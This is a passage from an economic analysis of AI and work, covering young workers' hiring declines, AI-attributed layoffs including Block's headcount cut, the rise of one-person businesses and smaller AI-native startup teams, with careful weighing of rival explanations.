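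Both findings can be true. Fairlie and Wu looked at all recent graduates, and the most exposed to AI are a minority of that group. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop also counts as employed. A real loss of entry-level office jobs could therefore fail to show up in national unemployment. It might not show up in headcount at the firms that stopped recruiting either, if those firms were growing.

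### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

A policy brief by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, dates declines in the hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI, in both the United States and Britain, to 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year, so few companies could have changed their hiring because of it before 2023. Technology companies were also ending a hiring boom in 2022, and the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March.

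Using US government records, Tucker (2026) found that young people's employment fell by 12.4% in exposed industries, and attributed up to a quarter of the fall to interest rates. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), adjusted data suggest that some of the trends in those records may have begun before ChatGPT.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some of the divergence started before generative AI was widely used. They argue that young workers in exposed jobs had done unusually well during the pandemic, had only returned to their earlier relative position by November 2022, and have since fallen below it. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remained when the researchers left out technology firms.

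The pattern looks less unusual when compared with earlier recessions. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) measured how much employment changed in exposed industries compared with others, for workers aged 22–24 and 35–44, and subtracted the older group's result from the younger group's. The relative decline for the young was about 16% in the recent period (−0.178 in logarithms), compared with about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–2009 recession, both before generative AI existed.

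The recent decline differs from the earlier ones in two ways. The United States has not had a recession since 2022, and the recent figure is outside the usual range for periods without one. In both earlier slumps, employment in exposed industries also fell for older workers, whereas this time it held steady or rose slightly. A general downturn would probably hurt both younger and older workers, so AI remains a plausible cause. But when Meng and Chen randomly reassigned the exposure labels among similar industries, gaps as large as the real one appeared in about 12% of these reassignments.

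Meng and Chen also question how clearly anyone can separate less hiring from more departures. Someone who starts a job in April and leaves in June counts as both a hire and a departure that quarter, but is not on the payroll at the end of it. Whether such people are counted changes how much of the decline appears to come from weak hiring. Meng and Chen conclude that settling the question requires employers' own records of recruitment, replacement and dismissal.

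### Evidence from firms that use AI

Exposure measures what AI could do in a job, not whether an employer uses it. Studies of actual adoption have mixed results. In one study covered by Meng and Chen's review, American firms that adopted AI slowed their hiring of junior staff. In another, firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study in which firms with high exposure hired less, particularly for junior positions.

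The most detailed evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys of AI use to official records of everyone's job and pay. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, that workers said they benefited, and that new AI-related tasks had appeared. Yet pay and recorded hours did not change, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after adoption. The same was true for heavy users and for workplaces that had invested substantially in AI.

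Young Danes' employment in exposed jobs fell, but no more at workplaces that encouraged the use of chatbots than at others. This counts against the view that AI caused the American decline, because if AI were replacing junior staff, their employment would presumably have fallen more where its use was encouraged. Employers everywhere may instead have hired less because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they had introduced it. The Danish figures also cover a period before capable AI agents, when a chatbot could help with a task but rarely finish one alone.

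### How much the null results rule out

A study that finds no effect may be too imprecise to detect one. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) estimates how large an effect could have gone undetected. It starts with surveys of American workers, who between late 2024 and mid-2026 spent 4.1–6.3% of their hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4–2.2% of their hours. By these reports, each hour spent using AI saved about 0.36 hours.

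If employers converted all the time saved by AI into job cuts, an occupation that did 20% of its work with AI would lose about 7% of its jobs (0.2 × 0.36). Meng and Chen repeated a well-known comparison by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, which had found no clear decline in exposed occupations. Their margin of error included job losses of up to 0.39 for each unit of work time spent with AI, or about 8% in the same occupation, so the comparison could not rule out that employers had converted all the saved time into job cuts.

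A second comparison, based on work by Bharat Chandar, was consistent with losses of up to 0.45. Full conversion would mean a loss of 0.35, so the comparison could not rule it out. A third comparison followed 686 occupations from 2022 to 2025, and its uncertainty would have to shrink by 51–64% to rule out full conversion.

These calculations don't show that any jobs disappeared, since the data are equally compatible with no loss. They also rest on assumptions, chosen after the results were known, about how AI use is spread across occupations. The Danish limit of 2% is much tighter, but it is about as large as the share of hours that American workers say AI saves them. Across the economy, then, the strongest null results rule out large job losses so far, but not losses proportional to how much people have used AI.

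If AI saves 2% of a company's hours and the company reduces jobs to match, its headcount falls by 2%. An outsider could not distinguish that drop from one caused by a slightly weaker year.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Companies that cut jobs increasingly give AI as the reason. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the layoffs attributed to AI are about 0.3% of the total.

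The cuts are concentrated in a few large companies. Yu and colleagues report that Oracle cut about 30,000 jobs, Amazon 16,000 and Dell 11,000 in the first quarter of 2026. They also list Block (4,000) and Meta (more than 2,000). Almost all of these companies gave AI-related restructuring as the main reason.

Such statements are weak evidence that AI is replacing workers, because companies choose how to explain their cuts. A company that blames AI appears to be ahead of its rivals and avoids admitting that it hired too many people, which would suggest bad management. Investors may also reward companies for blaming AI. Block's share price rose by more than 24% when it announced its cuts, according to VentureBeat.

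Job cuts can also be "AI-related" because a company needs money for AI. Early in 2026, Amazon signalled about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on AI. If the 16,000 jobs it cut cost $200,000 each, the cuts would save $3.2 billion, less than 2% of that spending. Funding data centres can't be the whole explanation, but a company under pressure to spend more on AI will look for savings elsewhere, whether or not AI can do the work of the people it lays off.

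Counting announcements also leaves out most of the substitution that economists expect, which happens without layoffs when companies don't replace people who leave. The total can therefore be too low, though it can also be too high because some of the layoffs had other causes.

### Block's 40% cut

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced in February 2026 that it would cut about 4,000 jobs, around 40% of its staff. Block is the most useful of these cases because it backed its explanation with figures for gross profit per employee. Estrada (2026), in *Why Block’s COO is tracking ‘gross profit per employee’*, reports figures Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operations chief, gave in an interview. Gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed near that level while the workforce grew from a few thousand to about 13,000. It then rose to $750,000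 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and Block is aiming for about $2 million in 2026.

Ahuja credits AI tools, including Goose, an agent that Block built. She said that output per engineer had risen 40% since September 2025, and that a risk model that once took a full quarter to build now took a fraction of the time. These are the company's own figures, and output per engineer can rise without a matching rise in what the business earns.

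The 2026 target depends mostly on the headcount cut. Payment Expert (2026) reports gross profit of $10.36 billion in 2025 and company guidance of $12.2 billion for 2026. Dividing these figures by gross profit per employee gives the approximate number of staff.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit ($ billion) | 8.9 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Gross profit per employee ($) | 750,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
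| Implied employees | 11,800 | 10,400 | 6,100 |

Gross profit is due to rise by 18% in 2026, while headcount falls by about 41%. Roughly three quarters of the planned doubling in gross profit per employee therefore comes from having fewer employees, and one quarter from growth in gross profit. Headcount also fell in 2025, which accounts for nearly half of that year's rise in the ratio.

The rival explanation is that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, partly conceded this on X, writing that Block had over-hired because he had built separate company structures for Square and Cash App, and that it had corrected this in mid-2024. He argued that the over-hiring explanation ignored how much more complex the business had become since it moved into lending, banking and "buy now, pay later" loans.

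Ahuja responded to the same criticism by pointing to gross profit per employee (Fortune, 2026). She implied that if Block had been bloated, this ratio would have fallen as the workforce grew, and it did not. Inflation weakens that argument, because American consumer prices rose by about 19% between 2019 and 2023, so a ratio that stayed at $500,000 fell by about 16% in real terms. The ratio would also normally rise at a growing software business.

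Tunguz estimated that revenue per employee at a software company of about Block's age typically grows by 5–10% a year. At 10% a year, Block's $500,000 in 2019 would have reached about $890,000 by 2025, close to the $1 million it reported. Most of the rise up to 2025 could therefore be Block catching up after years of heavy hiring. The $2 million target is far above that trend and would need another explanation, such as AI or a willingness to run the company with too few people.

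Hitting the target would not show which of those explanations is right, because Block could come close to it without help from AI. If gross profit did not grow in 2026, 6,100 employees would still bring in about $1.7 million each, 70% more than in 2025. The figure would be the same if Block had moved the work to contractors whose pay does not count against gross profit. Better evidence would be whether Block can keep growing at the smaller size for several years without rehiring or spending more on outside services.

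## Businesses with no employees

If AI lets one person do work that used to need a small team, part of the effect will be outside companies with staff, because more people will work for themselves. The US Census Bureau calls a business with taxable receipts and no paid employees a nonemployer business. Typical owners are freelancers, drivers, consultants and people who sell things online. An increase in the number of these businesses could mean that AI is doing work that colleagues would have done, but the number was rising long before generative AI.

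### Two official counts

The Census Bureau compiles Nonemployer Statistics once a year from tax returns, including businesses with receipts of at least $1,000, or $1 in construction. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Provides Resources, Data Tools, Website for Small Businesses* (2026) reports 30,427,808 of these businesses in 2023, or 78.4% of all American business establishments. Together they took in nearly $1.8 trillion, an average of a little under $60,000 each. In May 2026, the latest figures were still for 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

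The Bureau's other source, Business Formation Statistics, is a monthly count of applications for an employer identification number, or business tax number. *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026), released on 9 July, reported 531,423 applications for the month. An application shows only that someone intends to start a business, and many applicants never do.

The Bureau labels an application high-propensity if it looks likely to lead to a firm with a payroll. According to the definition that DatasetIQ reproduces, an application qualifies if any of these is true:

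- It comes from a corporation.
- The applicant is hiring employees, buying a business or changing its legal form.
- The applicant gives a date for the first wage payment.
- The business is in manufacturing, retail stores, health care or restaurants.

In June 2026, 28% of U.S. business applications were "high-propensity", meaning the Census Bureau considered them likely to become businesses with a payroll. Researchers estimate the number of solo businesses by subtracting these from the total. Since January 2026, the Bureau has excluded internet sellers from the high-propensity group for all years of data, so the remainder now includes more internet sellers.

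This remainder is an imperfect measure of solo businesses. Only about a third of even the high-propensity applicants become employers, according to a government study that Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox cites in an article republished on Advisor Perspectives. Many solo businesses also never apply for an employer identification number, because a sole proprietor (someone who alone owns an unincorporated business) can use a personal Social Security number instead. Goetz, Hyatt and colleagues (2025) found in *Business owners and the self-employed* that 68% of nonemployer businesses in 2019 were sole proprietors without one. Even so, the two official sources have moved closely together in the past, according to research that Palagashvili described in an interview for the Hoover Institution (2026).

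### The smallest workable firm

The argument that AI encourages people to work alone draws on the work of the economist Ronald Coase. In 1937, he asked why companies employ people when they could buy each piece of work from an outsider. He answered that buying has costs, such as finding someone, agreeing on terms and checking the result. A company hires when these costs exceed the cost of managing an employee. Technology that changes either cost can change how much work companies do in-house.

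Palagashvili applies this argument to professional services. A consultant used to rely on colleagues for research, editing and slides. If AI can do enough of that, the consultant can leave the firm and work alone. Suppose each consultant needs 600 hours of support a year and an assistant works 1,800 hours. Three consultants keep one assistant busy, so the smallest efficient firm has four people. If AI takes over 80% of the support work, each consultant has 120 hours of it left, or a little over two hours a week.

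If all three consultants then start their own one-person businesses, payroll employment falls by four and the number of nonemployer businesses rises by three. Only the assistant has lost work to AI, so both figures overstate how many people AI has replaced.

Coase's argument is consistent with firms keeping some employees. Steven Davis, the economist who interviewed Palagashvili, asked why AI would not equally produce more firms with a few employees, and she agreed that it might. But hiring even one person brings a lot of paperwork, which gives owners a reason to stay solo if they can.

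AI could also make companies larger. The economics writer Noah Smith, in a post republished by Asia Times, points out that AI makes it easy to fake a company, with a website and good reviews. If checking outsiders becomes harder, firms will prefer to keep work in-house. He thinks the result might be many solo businesses and a few enormous employers.

### Solo applications since 2024

Palagashvili's 2026 study compares sectors where many firms use AI (professional services, information, education, and finance and insurance) with sectors where few do (construction and wholesale trade). Solo-type applications in the two groups moved roughly in parallel from 2015, including through the pandemic boom, then diverged in 2024, mostly in the second half of the year.

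Palagashvili then checked the result against the Current Population Survey, which asks 60,000 households a month about their work. She counted self-employed people who said they had no paid employees. She also compared the ten occupations most exposed to AI, such as accountants and management analysts, with the ten least exposed, such as roofers.

| | Period | Exposed to AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
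| Solo-type applications, by sector | Early 2024 to early 2026 | +26.8% | −0.4% |
| Solo self-employed people, by sector | Since 2024 | +7.9% | −2.1% |
| Solo self-employed people, by occupation | 2022–2023 to 2025 | +20% | About 0% |

The first two rows are more consistent than they look. Applications measure how many people try to start a business, while the survey measures how many are running one. If a third of solo businesses close each year and new ones replace them, 27% more openings would increase the total by about 9% after a year, which is close to the survey's 7.9%.

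Two independent sources agree, so a fault in either one is less likely to explain the result. But both comparisons depend on which sectors are in each group. Sector figures in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) show that all applications (solo or not) rose by about 36% in Palagashvili's four exposed sectors between October 2022 and March 2026. They rose by 2% in her two comparison sectors, but by about 8% in all sectors outside the exposed group combined. Growth in the comparison group was unusually low because it includes wholesale trade, where applications fell by 18%.

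Professional services accounted for about 80% of the extra applications in the exposed group. Applications in finance and insurance, the sector with the highest exposure score, rose by only 6.7%, slightly less than in construction. Something specific to consultants, designers and similar professionals might therefore explain much of the difference.

The stock exchange company Nasdaq (2026) also credits AI with much of the recent growth. It found that solo-type applications had risen by more than 20% since early 2025, while applications from firms likely to hire were largely flat. According to Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom*, nearly half of the growth in solo applications came from industries that use AI heavily, such as technology, finance and professional services.

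Nasdaq links the acceleration in applications to AI agents because it happened as agents became available. Gallacher also links a rise from mid-2024 to agents. Timing alone is weak evidence, because AI has improved so often since 2022 that almost any starting date would coincide with some advance.

### Fewer plans to hire, even where AI matters little

Gallacher's study covers 19 sectors instead of two groups. It scores each sector's exposure by how well AI can do the tasks in its occupations, then compares the scores with the growth in applications between October 2022 and March 2026. A one-point higher exposure score is associated with about 15 percentage points more growth. In the monthly results, a small effect appeared in early 2023, faded, returned in spring 2024, and has grown since.

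The finding is weaker under some other methods. When Gallacher treats the whole period after ChatGPT's release as one block, the effect is not statistically significant. Gallacher attributes this to averaging in the early months, when there was little effect. A comparison of US states also shows no effect.

Gallacher also estimated the link for applications likely to lead to hiring. The table shows the expected change at three levels of exposure, based on those estimates.

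| Exposure score | All applications | High-propensity | With a planned date for paying wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (close to construction) | −2% | −25% | −39% |
| 0 (close to retail) | +13% | −13% | −28% |
| +1 (close to information) | +28% | −1% | −17% |

Business applications with planned wages fell at every level of AI exposure. The decline was steepest in the least exposed sectors and mildest in the most exposed. Gallacher suggests that the overall decline fits an AI-driven move towards businesses with no employees. If AI were the main cause, however, the decline should be steepest in the most exposed sectors.

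The same pattern affects Palagashvili's finding that high-propensity applications in her exposed sectors fell by 6.4% between early 2024 and early 2026, which she contrasts with the growth in solo-type filings. Gallacher's estimates, which cover a longer period, suggest that plans to hire held up better in exposed sectors than elsewhere. This weakens the case that the fall is a sign of AI replacing first hires. Exposure to AI is associated with more new businesses of every kind, and with only a slight shift away from hiring.

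### Remote work

The sectors most exposed to AI also tend to be those where people can most easily work from home, with a correlation of 0.91 across Gallacher's 19 sectors. Someone who already works from home, and whose clients are used to video calls, can go independent with or without AI.

Gallacher tested remote work as a rival explanation. Across the 19 sectors, exposure to AI accounts for 41% of the variation in application growth and the ability to work remotely for 38%. Together they account for barely more, so their effects can't be separated in these data. Across 82 more narrowly defined industries, remote work accounts for 36% of the variation and AI exposure for 25%. Once remote work is included, the estimated effect of AI exposure turns slightly negative and is no longer statistically significant.

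Gallacher replies that the ability to work remotely is almost a by-product of work that AI can do, so controlling for it removes part of AI's effect. That explains why the effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause. The timing is a better argument for AI, because remote work spread in 2020 and the exposed sectors did not pull permanently ahead of the others until 2024. Davis thinks remote work may have made clients comfortable with freelancers, which would have made AI's effect larger than it would have been otherwise.

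### Growth before generative AI

The number of U.S. businesses with no employees rose every year from 1997 to 2023 except 2008, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year*. It grew an average of 2.7% a year between 2012 and 2023, compared with 1.1% for businesses with employees. Growth reached 4.9% in 2021 and 4.7% in 2022, then fell to a below-average 2.1% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

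The increase in 2022 is also hard to interpret. The U.S. Census Bureau had long assumed that a business with receipts above certain limits must have employees, whatever its tax return said. In 2022 it raised these limits, and the number of high-earning nonemployers jumped, according to *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026), a post on the blog of the payments company Stripe. The Bureau's *Nonemployer Statistics Methodology* recommends against analysing several years of the figures as a time series, because of this and other changes.

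Business applications also grew most before generative AI. Roam's *America's startup boom has a remote work engine* (2026) reproduces Census totals of 3.5 million applications in 2019, 5.4 million in 2021 and 5.7 million in 2025, so almost nine tenths of the increase happened by 2021. Some of that early growth came from the Paycheck Protection Program, a pandemic loan scheme that required little more than a tax number. The scheme closed in May 2021, but applications never fell back to their earlier level.

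The shift away from businesses that hire began even earlier. Fox reports that high-propensity applications made up 60% of the total in the mid-2000s. Their share was 38% in 2019 and 30% in 2025, according to The Economist's *America has become an entrepreneur's paradise*, so about three quarters of the decline came before the pandemic. Smith lists possible reasons, including health insurance that people can buy without an employer, tax deductions that favour the self-employed, and websites that handle payments and publishing for a single owner.

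AI may still have had an effect since 2024, but it can explain only growth above the earlier trend. Researchers have to estimate that trend from a period that includes the pandemic.

### Online sellers and drivers

Retail accounted for 65.3% of the rise in applications in 2025, according to Williams (2026) of the US Small Business Administration. Monthly retail applications averaged 95,855 that year, up from 78,063 in 2021–2024. Retail is only moderately exposed to AI. Tax changes are a more direct explanation, since Axios reports that they pushed people who sell through sites such as Etsy and eBay to register as businesses. Someone who had been selling for years could therefore be counted as a new business without any increase in sales.

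The large share for retail seems to conflict with Nasdaq's finding that industries with high AI use produced nearly half of the growth, but the two studies use different starting points, and Nasdaq looks only at solo-type applications. Gallacher reports only 77,200 retail applications for March 2026, which would fit a temporary surge, although changes in the Bureau's industry codes may also have affected the number.

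Online sellers cannot explain Palagashvili's result, because neither of her groups includes retail. Tedeschi and colleagues note that business registrations also accelerated in Australia, Finland and France in 2025, which an American tax rule would not cause. They also looked for signs of fraud or inactive businesses among Stripe's customers. New customers who joined in 2025 were about 30% more likely to reach $1 million in revenue within a year than those who joined in 2023. Stripe can't tell solo businesses from employers in these data, so the gain may have come partly from firms with staff.

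Much of the growth in nonemployer businesses between 2022 and 2023 came from gig work, in which people take on short jobs through an app. The number of these businesses rose by about 616,000. Transport and warehousing contributed 202,000, a third of the increase, including almost 122,000 in taxi and limousine services. A person who drives for a ride-hailing app counts as a business with no employees, just like an independent consultant. These drivers did not start their businesses because of AI, and driverless cars may eventually put some of them out of work.

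### Sidelines and short-lived businesses

If AI were letting one person do the work of several, receipts per business should rise. Fox finds that inflation-adjusted average receipts have fallen over the past quarter century while the number of businesses has grown. He concludes that many people start these businesses as insurance against losing a job, for personal satisfaction or to help pay the bills, and that the boom can feel "less like a boom than a cry for help".

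An average can hide a few very successful owners. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) covers startups with a single founder that incorporated through Stripe Atlas, a service for setting up companies. The median startup's revenue in its first six months was 23% lower in 2025 than in 2024, while revenue at the top tenth was 19% higher. Successful founders may be using AI to do more alone, while the ease of starting a company attracts many others who earn very little. These startups may have employees, so they only partly overlap with nonemployer businesses.

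Many owners also have another job. Goetz and colleagues linked business tax returns to wage records and found that about 33 million people, or 17.3% of workers, had some self-employment income in 2019. More than half of them (9.5% of workers) also earned wages. A teacher who tutors at weekends counts as both self-employed and a wage earner, but if AI started writing her worksheets, neither measure of substitution would capture it.

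In March 2019, the household survey that Palagashvili used found about 15 million self-employed workers, including those with employees, which is less than half the number in the tax records. Palagashvili's results are therefore a better guide to people who mainly work for themselves, and the official count of nonemployers is a better guide to side income.

Even the survey can have a small sample for a single occupation. Palagashvili reports that the share of management analysts who work for themselves without employees rose from 5.6% in 2022–2023 to 7.0% in early 2026. The country has roughly a million management analysts, so the survey probably reaches a few hundred in a month, of whom perhaps two or three dozen work alone. A few more respondents who work alone could account for much of the increase.

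Solo businesses also open and close at a high rate. Of the sole proprietors operating in 2018, 36.4% had closed or were inactive a year later. At that rate, roughly eight million sole proprietors without an employer identification number close or become inactive each year, while the total number of nonemployer businesses grows by well under a million in a typical year. A slightly lower closure rate could therefore raise the total as much as many new AI-assisted businesses would.

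Self-employment income is also less secure than wage income. Of the people who lived only on self-employment income in 2018, 73.5% still did in 2019, while 16.5% had no paid work. By comparison, 90% of people with wage income in 2018 still had some in 2019.

### No employees, but other workers

A business with no employees may rely on other people's work. Suppose a consultant has receipts of $200,000 and pays a freelance designer $40,000. The consultant appears to bring in $200,000 alone, although two people did the work. The designer is also a nonemployer business, so official figures include both businesses, with total receipts of $240,000, although the consultant's clients paid only $200,000. If AI replaces the designer, one of the two businesses disappears.

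Some of these businesses lease a full staff. A dental practice, for example, can transfer all 12 of its workers to an employee-leasing company, which handles their pay and benefits and leases them back. The practice then has no payroll of its own and may count as a nonemployer. The Census Bureau says it has no reliable way to identify such firms and tries to remove them by excluding businesses with high receipts. Raising the receipts limits in 2022 may therefore have let more of them into the count.

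Others are simply new. In a Federal Reserve survey of 5,027 nonemployer firms in autumn 2025, nearly a third planned to add employees within a year (Meyer and Wiersch 2026, *2026 Chartbook on Nonemployer Firms*). Those plans may be too hopeful, since Davis says that only a modest share of businesses that start without plans to hire ever do. But if a large share of the recent solo businesses do hire, the rise in solo applications will have been an early sign of job creation.

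### Replacing a job, adding one or sheltering someone

A new solo business has the same effect on the statistics whatever the owner would otherwise have done.

| What happens | Payroll jobs | Nonemployer businesses | Has AI replaced someone's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant resigns and sells the same work back to the firm | −1 | +1 | No |
| A consultant resigns and uses AI instead of an assistant, whom the firm then lays off | −2 | +1 | Yes |
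| An accountant keeps her job and uses AI to start a weekend business | 0 | +1 | No |
| A graduate who can't find a job starts freelancing | 0 | +1 | Only if AI is the reason for the lack of jobs |
| A freelance translator loses clients to AI and gives up | 0 | −1 | Yes |

The last row matters because freelancers are among the easiest workers for AI to replace. The Ramp study of freelance marketplaces found that some firms cut their spending on freelancers after ChatGPT's release. When AI replaces freelancers in this way, the number of nonemployer businesses falls.

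Management analysts provide the best evidence for the first row. Their total employment kept growing while more of them worked alone, which suggests that the work moved rather than disappeared. Palagashvili likewise describes the occupation as being reorganised, not displaced. Davis suspects that most of the new owners, like the accountant, had ambitions they previously lacked the means to pursue.

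Other evidence supports the idea that some people work for themselves because they lack good job options. Fox cites economists at the universities of Wisconsin and Missouri who found that nonemployer businesses grew fastest in places with low incomes and home values, which suggests that some owners had few alternatives. Palagashvili recalls students who had given up on job applications and planned to work for themselves. She points out that payroll records, the main evidence of weaker hiring of young people, would miss anyone who did so. However, Goetz and colleagues found that people under 35 were less likely than older workers to be self-employed in 2019, and that young people who were self-employed tended to have a wage job too.

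The possible effect on jobs is small so far. People filed about 30,000 more business applications in Palagashvili's exposed sectors in March 2026 than in October 2022, a rate of about 360,000 more a year. If each became a full-time business and removed one payroll job, the annual loss would be a little over 0.2% of American payroll employment. The actual loss must be much lower, because many applicants never start a business and many owners keep their jobs.

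Business applications also gave little advance warning. The gap between exposed and other sectors opened in 2024, after hiring of young people in exposed jobs had already weakened. Applications could still be an early sign of people leaving established firms to work alone, since the monthly figures appear within about two weeks.

Finding out what owners did before they started their businesses requires records that follow the same person from wage work to self-employment. Goetz and colleagues built a database that can do this, but their published results end in 2019.

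## Team size and valuation of startups

Some solo founders later sell a share of their company to investors, which puts a price on the whole company. Dividing that price by the number of employees gives valuation per employee. Investors base the price on a startup's prospects, often before it has any revenue, so valuation per employee could move earlier than measures based on sales or payrolls. But it also changes with investors' optimism, even if the same people do the same work.

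### What investors pay for

A simple formula for the value of a company is:

V = π/(r − g)

Here π is next year's profit, r is the yearly return investors require (the discount rate), and g is the yearly profit growth they expect to continue indefinitely. Suppose a company has 50 employees and expects a profit of $10 million. If investors require 12% and expect growth of 4%, the company is worth $10 million / (0.12 − 0.04) = $125 million, or $2.5 million per employee.

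| What changes | Profit ($ million) | r | g | Value ($ million) | Employees | Value per employee ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 12% | 4% | 125 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Investors expect faster growth | 10 | 12% | 10% | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| Investors accept a lower return | 10 | 8% | 4% | 250 | 50 | 5 |
| AI does the work of ten employees | 12 | 12% | 4% | 150 | 40 | 3.75 |

The last row assumes that the AI is free and that the ten employees it replaces each cost $200,000 a year. Replacing them, a fifth of the staff, raises value per employee by half. A higher growth forecast quadruples it with no change in staff. The company's value is most sensitive to the forecast when g is close to r. If investors raised their forecast from 10% to 11%, the value would double again, to $1 billion.

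The supply of capital affects startup valuations through r, the expected return that investors accept. When venture capital funds have more money than they can place in promising startups, they bid against each other and settle for a lower return, so valuations rise.

The formula doesn't work if g is as high as r, and many startups double their sales every year. Investors therefore forecast profits for the fast-growing years, apply the formula to the slower growth they expect afterwards, and discount the result to today. Most of the value then comes from profits many years away.

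Published valuations are also less reliable than stock market prices. If a fund pays $20 million for a tenth of a startup, the press reports a valuation of $200 million. But the fund usually has the right to get its money back first if the startup is sold at a low price. The founders' and employees' shares lack that right, so they are worth less than the fund's, and the whole company is worth less than $200 million.

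### Smaller teams at AI-native firms

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares startups built around AI with other startups of the same industry and age. Its main sample comes from Y Combinator, an American programme that funds and coaches very young startups. Of the 2,891 startups that took part between 2020 and 2024, 990 had tagged themselves as AI companies, according to *The rise of the AI native firm*, Antoine Buteau's summary of the paper. Kim and Koning found January 2025 staff records for 2,233 of the 2,891 in Revelio Labs' data.

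Kim and Koning also studied American startups in PitchBook, a database of investment deals, that first raised venture capital between 2020 and 2024. These startups have no tags, so they trained a model to recognise AI companies from their descriptions. The model scores an AI startup higher than a non-AI startup 81% of the time.

In the Y Combinator sample, AI startups had 25% fewer employees than comparable startups. The gap in the PitchBook sample was 12%, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*. Mislabelled companies may explain some of the difference between the two gaps, because they make AI startups and comparable startups look more alike.

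Y Combinator's AI startups had about 13 employees on average and its other startups 42, a gap of 69% before any adjustment. Most of that gap disappears when Kim and Koning compare startups within the same industry and cohort. AI companies probably make up a larger share of recent cohorts, which had little time to hire before January 2025. Comparing AI startups with startups in general therefore greatly exaggerates the difference.

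Engineers' share of the staff was 13% higher at the AI startups than at other startups, while the shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower. The AI startups' hierarchy was also flatter by half a level, on a scale of seven. The difference in team size lasted for at least three years after the startups left the programme.

Investors valued the two groups about equally, although the AI startups had fewer people. With equal valuations, a team that is 25% smaller has a 33% higher valuation per employee. In the PitchBook sample, AI startups had 12% smaller teams and a 76% higher valuation per employee. The smaller teams alone would raise valuation per employee by only 14%, so the AI startups' valuations must have been roughly 55% higher (1.76 × 0.88 ≈ 1.55). Higher valuations account for more than three quarters of the difference in valuation per employee in this sample,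 and smaller teams account for the rest.

### Work that moves into the product

Kim and Koning examined two ways AI could make a team smaller. Staff can use AI tools to work faster, or the company can build AI into its product so that customers rely on it instead of on the company's staff. Job advertisements from AI startups named tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot 2.6 times as often as other startups' did. But startups that mentioned these tools were no smaller than others once Kim and Koning accounted for other differences. Startups that built AI into their product had about ten fewer employees than comparable ones.

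Although job advertisements are a crude measure of how staff work, the result is evidence against the simplest interpretation of a small team, that AI is doing work the firm would otherwise have hired people to do. Gamma, whose software makes presentations from written requests, serves millions of users with about 30 employees. As with Lovable, its headcount doesn't show whether users would otherwise have paid someone to do the work.

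The gap is widest in services such as healthcare and media, where AI startups have about 30% of the staff of comparable firms. Part of this gap may exist because software companies already needed fewer staff than service companies. A company that sells an AI tutor may be in the same industry as one that employs tutors, but an app with recorded lessons would also have needed few staff in 2015.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firm size as depending on how well AI does individual tasks and how well it coordinates with others. The evidence it cites suggests that AI agents still coordinate poorly. In one study, uncoordinated groups of agents multiplied errors up to 17-fold. If AI does tasks well but coordinates poorly, the model predicts more small firms, while existing firms mostly change whom they employ. The paper treats Kim and Koning's 25% gap as consistent with this prediction,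 although selling software could produce the same gap.

### Selection and easy money

Kim and Koning describe their results as correlational. The startups in the main sample chose their own tags, and founders seeking investors have an obvious reason to choose "AI". The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that staff at AI-native startups are especially likely to be men, live in Silicon Valley and have degrees from elite universities. Founders who know many experienced engineers might build small, senior teams whatever their product.

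Ordinary new businesses show a much smaller change. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), which uses Chinese company registrations, found that firms founded after ChatGPT's release in areas with more AI expertise had 0.8% fewer executives. Firms had about two executives on average, so this is one fewer for every 62 firms. The measure leaves out other staff, so the effect on hiring could be larger, but the result suggests that Y Combinator startups are not representative of typical new firms.

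AI startups also find it easier to raise money. The blog post *Do AI-enabled companies need fewer people?* reports that the average Series A round, usually a startup's first large fundraising, is $51.9 million for AI startups and $39.9 million for others. More money can explain a higher valuation, but it is a less obvious explanation for a smaller team, because a startup with more cash can afford more staff.

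Walker (2026), of the share-ownership platform Carta, writes in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever* that AI-native startups spend as much as ever or more, but that payments for AI models are replacing payroll. A startup with a smaller team therefore doesn't necessarily cost less to run. The spending on models also doesn't show that they are doing the work of missing staff, since much of it may pay for customers' use of the product.

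Learning News' *AI reshapes startup workforces with leaner, more productive teams* reports Revelio figures showing that Series A funding per employee at technology startups rose from about $160,000 in 2020 to more than $320,000, while the median team shrank from 57 people to 44 in 2024. With rounds of the same size, the smaller team would have raised the figure to about $207,000. Larger rounds account for the rest, more than half of the increase.

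### An experiment with 515 startups

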